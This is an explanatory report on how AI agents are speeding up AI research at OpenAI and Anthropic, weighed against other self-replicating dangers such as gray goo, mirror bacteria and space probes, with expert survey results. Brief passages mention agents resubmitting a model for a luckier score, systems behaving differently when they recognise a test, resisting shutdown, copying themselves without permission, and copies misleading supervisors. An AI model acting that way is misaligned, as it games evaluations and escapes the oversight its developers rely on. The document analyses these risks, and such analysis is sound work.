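OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had an automated "research intern". It uses the term for a system that works on clearly specified research tasks under human direction and can complete some tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

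OpenAI's staff use agents heavily. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth were each using more than $7,000 worth. ("Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who maintain equipment.) Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every eight-hour day a person worked, whereas before June their total running time had been less than the human total. But eight hours of an agent running is not the same amount of work as eight hours of a person's research. Researchers also ran more experiments than ever in August, though OpenAI notes that they had much more computing power.

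Over the six months to July, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. This is a long way from an agent that someone can leave alone for days. However, the figure counts a two-minute correction the same as an afternoon of rescue work, and an agent that needs one short correction in eight hours still saves most of the day. The sample also leaves out sessions whose outcome the automatic classifier couldn't determine, which may include some of the messiest research.

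OpenAI also sorted its agents' work by type. All types grew between January and August, especially technical help and the monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning remained a tiny part of the agents' output. People still set priorities and decided which ideas and results to pursue and whether to scale up a system.

### Whether progress has become faster

If AI were doing this much of the work, better models should be arriving sooner. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes it as the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August, the company said it did not believe its models had reached that threshold. In September, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the technical report that accompanied the model), it again found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. *AI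 R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi, reports that the system card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

Since then, the estimates have risen. The most detailed outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The researchers had access to Anthropic's data and staff from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They concluded that the company's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

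The main measurement behind this is a capability score that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The table compares this speedup with other measures of how much AI has helped at Anthropic.

| Measure | Multiple | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Staff estimates of their own productivity with the best internal model, October 2026 | about 12 | Working without AI |
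| Code merged per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 | 8 | 2024 |
| Median staff estimate of their own output, March 2026 | about 4 | Working without AI |
| METR's estimate of the pace of progress, October 2026 | about 2 | March 2024 to October 2025 |
| The same pace with only AI's share of the acceleration | about 1.8 | March 2024 to October 2025 |

The last row is simple arithmetic, since 80% of an increase from 1 to 2 is 0.8. Bottlenecks are a plausible reason why the multiples are much smaller for the company's progress than for individual output. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and the other 45% stayed at its old speed, the whole process would go only about twice as fast. Anthropic had already reported one such bottleneck in June, when people could no longer review code as quickly as Claude wrote it. Another reason is that staff probably overestimate their own gains.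 METR considered the October estimates, which came from informal polls on Slack, very weak evidence.

Even the estimate of a doubling may be too high. The benchmarks favour work that a computer can check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the following year look fast. The estimate could also be too low if automation is only beginning to take effect. Anthropic had estimated a factor of 1.7 in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's estimate was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

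On 10 November Anthropic told American regulators that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which the company says it based this judgment on its general pace and on "what we expect from future models", not on how its current models had performed. One day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think this model met the threshold, but was uncertain. These positions are compatible, but the filing is not a measurement. The best measurement is still METR's, and its range includes values well below two.

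### Why a faster pace might not sustain itself

Rodriguez describes the plot of Anthropic's scores as a line that suddenly gets about twice as steep around October 2025. This does not establish that AI research has become self-sustaining. If AI made researchers 1.8 times as productive and never helped more than that, progress would speed up once and then continue at the new pace. In a runaway loop, the pace would keep rising because each model helped more than the last. A single bend is consistent with both, and one year of data is too little to tell which is happening.

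The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that finished training in July, August–September and September–October. The dates alone don't establish that each model helped build the next, because a company can train several at once. If each did, a round of improvement would now take only a month or two.

Ramez Naam, who had earlier cited Intel as a self-improving loop that never ran away, doubts that AI research will run away soon. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimated in September 2026 that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If he means the threshold in Yudkowsky's fission comparison, a 10% improvement in AI would now lead to a further 1% or 2%, followed by ever smaller gains, for a total of about 11% to 12.5%. The loop would therefore add a little to progress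 from elsewhere.

Naam acknowledged that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be doing the same. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, one of his arguments was that there was no sign yet of progress accelerating. That was easier to defend when only public models could be compared. METR has since found an acceleration by including unreleased models, which weakens this part of his case.

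Naam's reading of OpenAI's data is better supported. He argues that AI still automates only short pieces of the research process, which is consistent with how often people intervened in tasks of four to eight hours. He returned to this in November in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, with newer data from OpenAI and Google. He found that the length of real research task OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than two well-known projections implied. One projection was based on METR's time horizons, and the other came from *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon automates AI research. He thinks benchmarks overstate AI's abilities because they consist of tidy tasks with clear answers. He used little data from Anthropic, which he says has not released anything as detailed.

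The two sides are partly describing different things, so both could be right. METR measured how fast Anthropic's models improve on well-defined tasks, while Naam looked at how much messy work OpenAI's agents can finish. A company's benchmark scores might rise twice as fast even if its agents still can't run a project, because people run the projects and use the agents to work faster.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, as Noahpinion reports, accept that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress takes more research spending than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies, in effect, that AI will get better at finding ideas faster than ideas get harder to find. He compares AI research to mathematics, where AI systems went from failing at simple arithmetic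 to solving famous open problems within about three years, and he estimates that an automated researcher could do about 50 times as much work a week as a person. That estimate is based on faster work and longer hours, though, and testing 50 times as many ideas would take far more computing power unless the automated researcher was also much better at choosing which ones to try.

The main reason not to read METR's result as evidence of a closed loop is that training compute kept growing, though no faster than before. The models in which software improvement feeds itself assume fixed computing power, a condition no leading company has ever worked under. Progress that kept speeding up while a company's chips and staff stayed constant would be much better evidence that the loop can sustain itself. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it was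 not confident of this, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

### What people still contribute

The speed-up at Anthropic began around October 2025. That December, Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) mentioned that some people thought Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, already met the definition of AGI, but called this an overstatement. If METR is right about the cause, systems that many observers declined to call AGI were soon speeding up AI research considerably. So a useful feedback loop does not require general intelligence in the sense of an educated adult's full range of abilities.

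The same evidence gives much weaker support to the idea that narrow systems could do the job. Claude and OpenAI's models are broad systems that can write code, read papers, find faults in equipment and explain results, and this breadth is a large part of why researchers find them useful. They also work alongside thousands of people. If generality is defined more narrowly as competence at every task in AI research, today's systems fall short by the companies' own accounts. Anthropic reported large gaps in Claude's judgment about which goals to pursue. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish summarises METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

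People therefore supply whatever generality the AI lacks, much as Vinge expected when he wrote about intelligence amplification. How much this arrangement can speed up research depends on how much of the work only people can do. Anthropic argues that progress would still compound even if Claude never learned to choose good research directions, because setting direction is a single-digit percentage of the work. If that share is 5% and people do it no faster than they do now, research could become at most 20 times faster.

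Even 5% may be too optimistic. As machines take over the easier work, the remaining work takes up more of everyone's time. The importance of a decision also has little to do with how long it takes, since a wrong choice of direction can waste weeks of experiments that Claude carries out perfectly. A system that took over the remaining work would need to judge which problems matter, and nobody yet knows whether better training on current research tasks would be enough to teach that.

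### Data the companies collect about themselves

Outsiders depend heavily on what AI companies choose to disclose. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases". Companies also choose what to count, and the things easiest to count, such as lines of code, are often the poorest measures of scientific progress.

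Staff surveys have been especially unreliable. In a May review, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in its February risk report, citing the small sample, the wording of the questions and earlier evidence that people struggle to judge how much AI helps them. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

Anthropic also had incentives to favor both higher and lower estimates. It was preparing to sell shares to the public in November 2026, and a company doing so might benefit from appearing to improve quickly. But its safety policy calls for serious precautions, including better protection against theft and closer monitoring of its own development work, once AI doubles the pace of research. That gave it a reason to prefer an estimate just below a doubling. Neither incentive necessarily affected the figures. METR's *Review of the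 "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the early warning threshold, although METR agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also thought that the public version of the August report understated the acceleration at the time.

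METR's study improves on self-reporting. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free access to their models. But Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but defended the decision by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. Readers can therefore see METR's estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, but not most of the reasoning behind it.

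METR and Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to interpret the evidence, so publishing all of it might not settle the matter. Regular figures from several companies, calculated in the same way, would at least show whether the pace keeps rising. OpenAI has said that companies, including OpenAI, should be required to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

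## How the dangers of replicators and of self-improving AI differ

An AI company can keep most of the evidence about a self-improving system to itself. A self-replicating machine loose outdoors would be harder to hide, because it would use materials, give off heat and leave copies of itself. Scientists have worried about such machines for decades. Freitas and Merkle name the physicist Freeman Dyson, who discussed them in a 1972 lecture, as perhaps one of the earliest to raise the safety problem.

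### Gray goo

The best-known danger from replicators is gray goo, in which microscopic machines break down living things to make copies of themselves until little of the biosphere is left. Drexler described it in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He imagined an "assembler", a machine smaller than a cell that builds things by putting atoms, or small groups of atoms, in place. In a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, he assumed an assembler contained a billion atoms and could place a million a second. It could then copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, which is close to the pace of the fastest bacteria.

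Ten hours contain 36 periods of 1,000 seconds. If the first assembler did all the copying itself, it would make 36 copies in that time, but if every copy also made copies, the number would double 36 times, to about 69 billion. Together they would weigh about a milligram. Another 30 doublings, which would take just over eight hours, would bring them to more than a ton.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes an unlimited supply of chemicals. Nobody has built such an assembler, and some chemists, including the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley, doubted that anyone could.

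### What would slow it down

Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, assumed that nanoreplicators were possible and asked what would limit them. He thought the smallest one able to digest every kind of living matter would have about 70 million atoms and copy itself in about 100 seconds. If nothing limited its growth, it could convert the whole biosphere into copies of itself in about two hours.

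Self-replicating machines drifting on the wind would need about a month to cover the Earth from one place. Releasing them at 10,000 evenly spaced places would cut this to six hours, and at a million places to 40 minutes. So distance gives good protection against an accident in one laboratory but very little against a well-organised attack. Shortages of particular elements could also slow the machines. Some designs of the time needed much more sulphur than living things contain, and waiting for it could make each copy take up to 41 times as long, though a better design might use less.

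Waste heat is a more serious limit. Freitas put the mass of all living things at about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. He also used Drexler's estimate that building a kilogram of carbon-rich machinery would release about 100 million joules, unless the designers made a special effort to save energy. Converting everything would therefore release

5 × 10¹⁵ kg × 10⁸ joules per kg = 5 × 10²³ joules

The Earth can lose this extra heat only by becoming warmer, which makes it radiate more. In Freitas's model, a planet about 4°C warmer radiates roughly 10¹⁶ watts more, about 500 times the rate at which people now use energy. Dividing the heat by 10¹⁶ watts gives 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months.

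Faster machines would make the planet hotter. If they copied themselves every 100 seconds until the Earth was about 19°C warmer, they would convert the first 0.001% of the biosphere in under two hours, but the rest would take about seven months. They would also be detectable early, because they would already be releasing 10¹⁶ watts after converting about two millionths of the biosphere. Freitas therefore recommended continuous satellite monitoring for unexplained hot spots. Machines slow enough to go undetected would need many years to convert the biosphere, and plants might replace some of what the machines consumed.

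The result depends heavily on the energy figure. Drexler thought that an extremely efficient process might release only a thousandth as much heat, so the last doubling could take about 17 minutes without boiling the water the machines needed. Freitas knew of no design that efficient. After billions of years of evolution, plants and other organisms still use about 38 million joules for each kilogram of carbon they capture. The heat limit is therefore convincing for any machine engineers can now describe, though it isn't a law of nature.

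### Three and a half hours' warning

Freitas's most alarming case is "gray dust", which consists of airborne machines that build themselves from air and run on sunlight. The most efficient ones he considered would copy themselves in about 46 minutes. Instruments could notice the dimming once the dust blocked about 1% of the sunlight, after almost two days of growth. About 3.5 hours later, the dust would block nearly all of it. (These times leave out how long the dust takes to spread around the world.)

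Instruments that could detect a millionth as much dust would increase the warning only from 3.5 hours to about 14, because the dust multiplies a millionfold in less than 11 hours. The defence would have to be in place beforehand. Freitas proposed storing 88 kilograms of defensive machines at each of a million sites, from which they could drag a fine net through the whole atmosphere in a day.

He also considered an attacker whose machines multiply quietly and then switch from copying to destroying. Defenders can keep the number of replicators steady if

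defenders ÷ replicators = time to find and disable one ÷ time to copy one

If a defensive machine needs ten seconds to break each replicator, and each replicator needs 100 seconds to copy itself, one defender for every ten replicators is enough to contain them. Defenders have an advantage because breaking a complicated machine is usually much easier than building one. They also don't have to replicate during the fight if someone has made enough of them in advance.

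Freitas concluded that all the cases he examined appeared to allow early detection. But detection helps only if someone can respond, and his defences need nanotechnology about as advanced as the attacker's. Bill Joy, a computer scientist who wanted people to give up this research, objected that a worldwide defence of this kind looked too dangerous to deploy. His objection has some force, since people would have to trust tiny machines in their air, their soil and possibly their bodies.

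### Factories that cannot live outdoors

Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued in "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" (2004) that nanotechnology's benefits don't require free-living replicators. They proposed "nanofactories", in which tiny machines stay fixed in place like tools on a production line. The factory supplies them with power, purified chemicals and instructions, and a machine removed from it would do nothing. One factory could still make the parts of another, so production could grow exponentially even though no part of it could move about, live off natural materials or mutate. Drexler (2004) summarised the message in *You have been 'grey gooed'* by saying that systems that don't replicate themselves are simpler and more efficient.

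Turning such a factory into gray goo would take a lot of deliberate work, because someone would have to add all the abilities a free-living replicator needs, such as movement and digestion, and fit them into a microscopic package. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology goes too far when it says, in a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, that molecular manufacturing poses "absolutely no risk" of creating gray goo by accident. Freitas called an accident highly unlikely, but thought deliberate experiments in artificial life might produce such a machine. A company might also want machines that live off their surroundings, for example to clean up oil spills.

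Misuse is harder to rule out. The center thought that gray goo would have almost no military or commercial value but could be a tool for blackmail. It also worried about hobbyists, since many people release computer viruses they barely understand. Phoenix and Drexler considered ordinary weapons a bigger problem, because nanofactories could make them more easily and governments would have more reason to pay for them. Drexler complained that talk of gray goo had distracted people from competition between states over such weapons.

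Freitas and Merkle favour banning dangerous designs while allowing safe ones under supervision. They argue that a ban on all research would fail and would mainly slow responsible groups that might otherwise develop defences. Their proposal depends on inspectors being able to tell safe designs from dangerous ones, which seems feasible if the safe ones stop working when unplugged.

### Why a machine is less likely to evolve

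A replicator that starts out harmless could become dangerous if copying errors let it evolve. Drexler argued that engineered machines are much less likely to evolve than organisms are. According to his summary in Futurismic's *Intelligent design vs. natural selection*, a system can evolve only if it regularly tolerates significant changes to some parts without matching changes in the others. It must also remain competitive after each change.

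Living bodies manage this partly because their parts adjust to one another as they grow. If a mutation makes a leg bone longer, the muscles, skin and blood vessels grow to fit it. The gears in a gearbox don't adjust, so a copying error that makes one of them larger jams the gearbox. Suppose an improved gearbox needs matching changes to three parts, and each change has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in any copy. All three will appear together in only one in 10¹⁸ copies, and natural selection can't add them one at a time because every halfway design is broken.

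In a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, Yudkowsky argues that organisms are easy to modify because they are the product of a long series of small modifications. He adds that a human designer can go directly to a precise design that any small change would break.

A reply to Drexler published by the Foresight Institute, a non-profit organisation that promotes nanotechnology, argued that evolution acts on the description from which a machine is built. Whether a machine can evolve therefore depends on whether small changes to its description produce other machines that work. If a single number in the description set the size of every gear, an error in that number might produce a larger gearbox that still worked. Similarly, because ordinary computer code breaks too easily to evolve, Thomas Ray designed an instruction set for Tierra in which random changes often left a working program.

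Designers can make a replicator easier or harder to change. They could store a 256-bit check number with the description and have each machine build a copy only if the two match. About one in 10⁷⁷ random errors would get past this check, and there would be fewer than 10³³ of Freitas's smallest machines even if they consumed the whole biosphere. The check itself could break, so a careful designer would include several. Freitas and Merkle likewise conclude that a machine can replicate without being able to evolve. However, a designer who wants the machines to evolve could leave these checks out.

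### When the machine that copies itself is the safer one

The Foresight Institute also compared two nanofactories to show that self-replication is a poor test of danger. One takes in acetylene gas, builds it into tiny blocks and assembles the blocks into products. The other takes in ready-made blocks and only assembles them. Both can make the same products, but the second, simpler machine does perhaps a tenth of the work.

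The simpler machine is much easier to turn into a replicator, because its designers could make it entirely out of blocks. A supplier could stop it from multiplying by refusing to sell any more blocks. The machine that starts from gas would need perhaps 100 times as much machinery to copy itself, but it would be far more useful to a hostile government trying to develop its own nanotechnology, because it makes the blocks that the simpler machine needs.

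The institute concludes that self-replication is "essentially worthless" as a measure of risk. The example supports a narrower conclusion, that how dangerous a replicator is depends on what it needs from people. A machine that copies itself from leaves and sunlight is harder to stop than one that needs purchased blocks.

### Mirror bacteria

Bacteria already copy themselves from materials they find around them. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, warned that mirror bacteria could be far more dangerous than any bacteria now living. Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life makes its proteins from left-handed building blocks and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Evolution could not produce one from existing life, because too many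 molecules would have to change at once, but scientists might eventually build one.

Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so Adamala and colleagues expect mirror bacteria to evade many of the defences of people, animals and plants. The viruses and many of the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check would also have trouble attacking mirror bacteria. The researchers cannot rule out deadly infections across a large share of plant and animal species, including humans, though they acknowledge their analysis is uncertain. Most of the 38 scientists were sceptical at first, and some had hoped to create mirror life themselves. Two of them write in Think Global Health that others could build such organisms within 10 to 30 years.

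Mirror bacteria lack some of the reassuring features of gray goo. They would probably give off no more heat than other bacteria, so satellites could not detect them by their heat, and they could evolve as they spread. Adamala and colleagues considered making them dependent on an ingredient that does not exist in nature, but evolution or human error could defeat this safeguard, and other people could deliberately remove it. Countermeasures might protect some people and crops, but nobody could deploy them throughout the world's ecosystems. Adamala and colleagues therefore recommend that no one create mirror bacteria, even with safeguards, and point out that most of the expected benefits are available in other ways.

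### The two dangers compared

The table compares a replicator whose design stays the same with an AI system that helps improve its successors. Mirror bacteria only partly fit the middle column because they could evolve.

| | Replicator with a fixed design | Self-improving AI |
|---|---|---|
| What grows | The number of copies | Ability, and often the number of copies too |
| What limits it | Materials, energy, waste heat and space | Computing power, time for experiments and the difficulty of new discoveries |
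| Response to countermeasures | None beyond what the designer built in | It may find a way round them |
| Goals | None is needed | Possible, depending on its design and training |
| Early signs | Heat, dust, missing materials or disease | Test results, faster research or unusual activity in computer logs |
| Main source of danger | Mostly misuse, at least for machines | Both accidents and misuse |
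| Suitable safeguards | Bans on free-living designs, withheld ingredients and surveillance | Control of chips and access, checks on each new version and training in safe behaviour |

The most important difference is how each responds to countermeasures. Once someone finds a weakness in a fixed replicator, the same method works against every copy, as it did against the Morris worm. An AI system that is good at research can also research the obstacles in its way. Existing agents find gaps in rules without being told to, as some Claude agents did when they resubmitted a model hoping for a luckier score. That was a minor problem because people could spot it and discard the results. Such behavior would be harder to deal with in a system that understood its safeguards better than the people who wrote them.

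A system with goals may also have a reason to resist being stopped, because being switched off would probably prevent it from achieving almost any long-term goal. Bostrom and others therefore expect systems with very different goals to behave alike in some ways, such as protecting themselves and acquiring resources. Replicators, like weeds, can be hard to remove without having any such reason. Self-improvement doesn't create goals by itself, though, and Drexler's research services could improve one another without any of them pursuing its own aim in the world.

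The harm a replicator does usually depends on how many copies there are, so a shortage that stops the copying also limits the harm. An AI system's capacity for harm is less closely tied to its size, because better software lets the same chips do more. A system might therefore become capable of serious damage before anyone notices that it has grown.

The early signs of self-improvement also appear mainly inside the companies that would have to act on them. Test scores can rise because the AI is better or only because it was better prepared for the test, and a system that recognises a test might behave differently during it. But a round of self-improvement takes longer than gray dust takes to replicate. As long as training a new model takes months, people have time to examine it before it helps to build the next one, though they may choose not to use that time.

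Accidents are a larger share of the danger from AI than from replicators because companies have more reason to build the dangerous abilities into AI. A manufacturer gains little from a nanofactory that can survive in a forest, so it can leave that ability out and still sell the product. AI companies want systems that can plan, write software and do research with little supervision, and those same abilities would make a system with badly chosen goals dangerous. A company could therefore build a dangerous system without intending harm. Misuse is also a serious risk, because whoever controlled a stolen or poorly guarded system could use its skills.

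The safeguards differ for the same reasons. Making a replicator depend on a rare ingredient works well if the replicator's design cannot change. AI similarly depends on advanced chips, so a government or company that controls the supply can limit how many systems run. But an AI system might learn to do more with the chips it has, so this safeguard weakens as the system improves. Giving the system safe goals could work for longer, but only if the goals survive every round of improvement, which developers would have to check each time.

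### Whether a replicator has to outwit anyone

According to one argument, gray goo threatens human survival only if the replicators are intelligent enough to outwit the people defending against them. A self-replicating machine has to find materials, cope with shortages and survive attacks. If it only follows simple instructions, people can work out what it does, pick it up and take it apart. Copying errors might eventually produce something more intelligent, as evolution produced people, and that would be dangerous. On this view, gray goo is an AI risk, and methods for giving AI safe goals would also make replicators safe. Unintelligent replicators could still cause a terrible disaster, but they could not destroy a society that actively defended even part of its resources.

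The argument is right about one kind of machine, a factory-sized replicator that moves across a continent digging up metal. It would be large, slow and easy to disable, so it would need a good understanding of its opponents to survive for long.

The argument applies less well to smaller and simpler replicators. A microbe or a floating plant that needs little more than water, sunlight and carbon dioxide can spread over a huge area without making any difficult decisions. About 50 million years ago, a floating fern called *Azolla* spread over the Arctic Ocean, and it may have removed enough carbon dioxide from the air to help cool the planet. This is evidence that a replicator without a brain can help to change the global climate, but not that a simple replicator could overwhelm people quickly, because the process took hundreds of thousands of years.

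A malicious designer can also do the thinking in advance. The Slammer worm could not reason, but its author had already chosen a fault for it to exploit. Someone designing a physical replicator could similarly give it a good hiding place, a poison or a resistance to the obvious treatments. The defenders would then be competing with the designer's intelligence, even though the replicator had none of its own. They could still win if they had enough time to find something the designer had overlooked.

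How much time they have depends on the attacker's head start. Suppose the attacker's machines and the defenders' machines both double every hour. If the attacker's machines start ten hours earlier, they will stay about a thousand times more numerous. But if a defensive machine can find and disable a replicator in ten seconds, then by Freitas's formula one is enough for every 360 replicators, so the defenders could cope with a head start of eight hours but not ten. With no defensive machines designed yet, even a much slower replicator might win.

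A replicator can be dangerous without outwitting its opponents, provided it keeps multiplying until an effective defence is ready. It might do this by spreading quickly, by staying hidden or because existing defences don't recognise it. Mirror bacteria, for example, would go unrecognised. Work on giving AI safe goals would not directly help against them, because bacteria have no goals to correct.

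The distinction between disaster and extinction is more convincing, although the claim that an unintelligent replicator could never cause extinction is too strong. Killing the last few survivors in shelters is much harder than killing most people, and an unintelligent replicator couldn't search for them. But it might kill them without searching. If gray dust blocked the sunlight for years, or a mirror bacterium persisted in soil and water everywhere, survivors would need a food supply that did not depend on the outside world. Few shelters, if any, could provide this for generations. Still, nobody has shown that an unintelligent replicator could cause extinction.

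### AI in charge of replicating industry

Many of the most worrying possibilities combine self-replication with AI. An AI system confined to data centres still depends on people to make its chips, run the power stations and replace worn-out equipment. If it controlled a robot economy that could reproduce all its own machinery, it could continue operating without human cooperation, and people would lose their simplest means of stopping it.

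The AI would in turn remove some of the weaknesses of an ordinary replicator. If copper became scarce, it could redesign motors to use aluminium. If someone attacked a factory, it could move production or build defences. It could do these things without improving itself. A system no more intelligent than a good engineering team would be dangerous if it controlled most of the world's factories and had the wrong goals.

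Heavy industry is at least slow and visible. Even by optimistic estimates, a robot economy would take about a year to double, and mines, power stations and factories under construction show up in satellite images. But people might see everything being built and not object, because the factories would be making them rich. The important decision is who can give the machines orders, and it has to be made well before human workers are no longer needed.

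### AI that copies itself

An AI system that could copy itself without permission would be harder to switch off, because shutting down one computer would leave copies running on others. Models already do well on many of the AI Security Institute's tests of the separate skills this would take. Administrators could stop such a system by fixing the faults it exploited, as they stopped the worms, unless it could also discover new ones.

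The need for suitable hardware is an obstacle to an AI copying itself. A worm of a few hundred bytes can run on almost any computer, but a leading AI model may need many expensive chips working together, and their owners are likely to notice if someone else is using them. Self-improvement could reduce this obstacle by producing a version that runs on cheaper machines.

A system trying to preserve its goals might find copying itself safer than improving itself, because an exact copy starts with the same goals and a more capable successor might have different ones. A system that could not solve this problem might prefer to multiply before trying to become more intelligent. The copies would also share the same faults. If one had learned to mislead its supervisors, all of them would have, so using one copy to check another would give less protection than it seemed to.

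### Probes among the stars

Self-replicating space probes would make both dangers impossible to correct. A probe would fly to another star, mine its asteroids, build several copies and send them on. About 38 doublings would produce enough probes to visit every star in the galaxy. Travel would take much longer than copying. A probe moving at 1% of light speed would need about ten million years to cross the galaxy, which is short compared with the galaxy's age of more than ten billion years.

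In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler argued that no other technological civilisations exist because we see no self-replicating probes in our solar system. Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983, according to an account in Centauri Dreams, that a sensible civilisation would never build such probes because it would foresee that it might become a victim too. They assumed much faster copying than Tipler did and concluded that the probes would by now be consuming a large part of the galaxy's raw materials. If nothing stopped the doubling, the descendants of one ten-ton probe would outweigh all the stars in the galaxy after about 123 doublings.

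Sagan and Newman's explanation requires every advanced civilisation to make the same choice, because a single exception could fill the galaxy. That much restraint seems unlikely, since people have built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons despite knowing that using them could be suicidal. But Tipler's conclusion doesn't follow from the missing evidence. Freitas replied in 1983 that it rules out only civilisations whose technology consumes resources on a large scale and is easy to notice. An inconspicuous probe might be in the asteroid belt without anyone having recognised it.

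Exploration doesn't require unlimited copying. Engineers could give each probe a counter that stopped its descendants from copying themselves after about 38 generations, much as most human cells stop dividing after about 50 divisions. All the descendants of a ten-ton probe would then together weigh less than a thousandth as much as Ceres, the largest asteroid. But the counter would have to survive millions of years of radiation and copying, and any line of probes that lost it would soon outnumber the rest.

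A probe would also need enough intelligence to build a factory from whatever it found at an unfamiliar star. If it could redesign its descendants, they could settle in more kinds of places, but they might also remove the counter. People on Earth could do little about it, because a report from a star 1,000 light-years away would take 1,000 years to arrive and their reply would take another 1,000.

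## What surveyed experts expect

Surveys can show which parts specialists accept and which they doubt in the case for an intelligence explosion. They are much weaker evidence about whether one will happen, because nobody has a track record of predicting such events.

### Whether the improvements would compound

The most detailed answers come from interviews with 25 researchers, conducted in August and September 2025 and reported in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofit organisations. The team had invited 182 people, found through recommendations and through papers and workshops on related subjects. It looked for people who disagreed with one another, so the numbers show a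 range of informed opinion but not how common each view is in the field.

The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as a process that speeds up with each round and eventually sustains itself without people. All but one of the interviewees acknowledged that AI might improve itself autonomously, and only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement. But 16 of the 25 also expressed scepticism about explosive growth. Field (2026) explains in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, a later article for general readers, that the dispute is about the word "recursive". Interviewees accepted that AI can help to improve AI, but disagreed about whether the gains would build on one another until growth became explosive.

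Twenty of the 25 experts named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, so at least 11 must have been both worried and sceptical. These views are compatible, because faster research could bring other dangers sooner even without runaway self-improvement.

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). They asked some respondents to judge an argument that was also in the series' first survey, in 2016. The argument is that once AI does nearly all research and development, better AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and that within five years this feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast. In both years, roughly three in ten thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct,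 and about half thought it unlikely or quite unlikely.

Someone could accept this argument without predicting an explosion, because it applies only once AI does nearly all research, and they might expect that stage to be a century away. The 2023 answers also predate nearly all the automation that Anthropic and OpenAI have reported.

### Why company researchers and academics disagree

Of the 21 interviewees who gave a clear answer, 12 expected existing trends to continue until AI could do the work of human AI researchers. Interviewees at leading companies mostly saw a fairly clear path to that point, while academics more often expected major obstacles that only new ideas could overcome.

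Field's interviewees gave three explanations: people who believe in the technology are more likely to join the companies, employees have watched models repeatedly beat expectations, and the companies have a financial reason to exaggerate. Academics face their own pressures, and one interviewee said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

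Outsiders should give company researchers' opinions extra weight if those researchers are more confident because they have seen better evidence, but not if confident people are just more likely to take such jobs. The four former company researchers are a useful comparison because they had worked inside but no longer depended on the salary. Their views were mixed, and four people are too few to settle the matter. Field and colleagues also used Claude to sort the transcripts into categories, so small differences between the groups mean little. Interviewing the same people before and after they moved from a university to a company would be a better test.

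### Whether general intelligence has to come first

Seventeen participants expected AI to become good at programming first and then gradually take over AI research. One company researcher said that a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good" at machine-learning research. If that is right, the self-improvement loop could begin with a fairly small group of related skills, though the interviewers did not ask about this directly.

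A startup founder saw more need for breadth. Current models are "spiky", meaning much better at some things than others. The founder suggested that more even ability would make rapid self-improvement more likely, because a system could then improve in every way it needed to without getting stuck on things it did badly.

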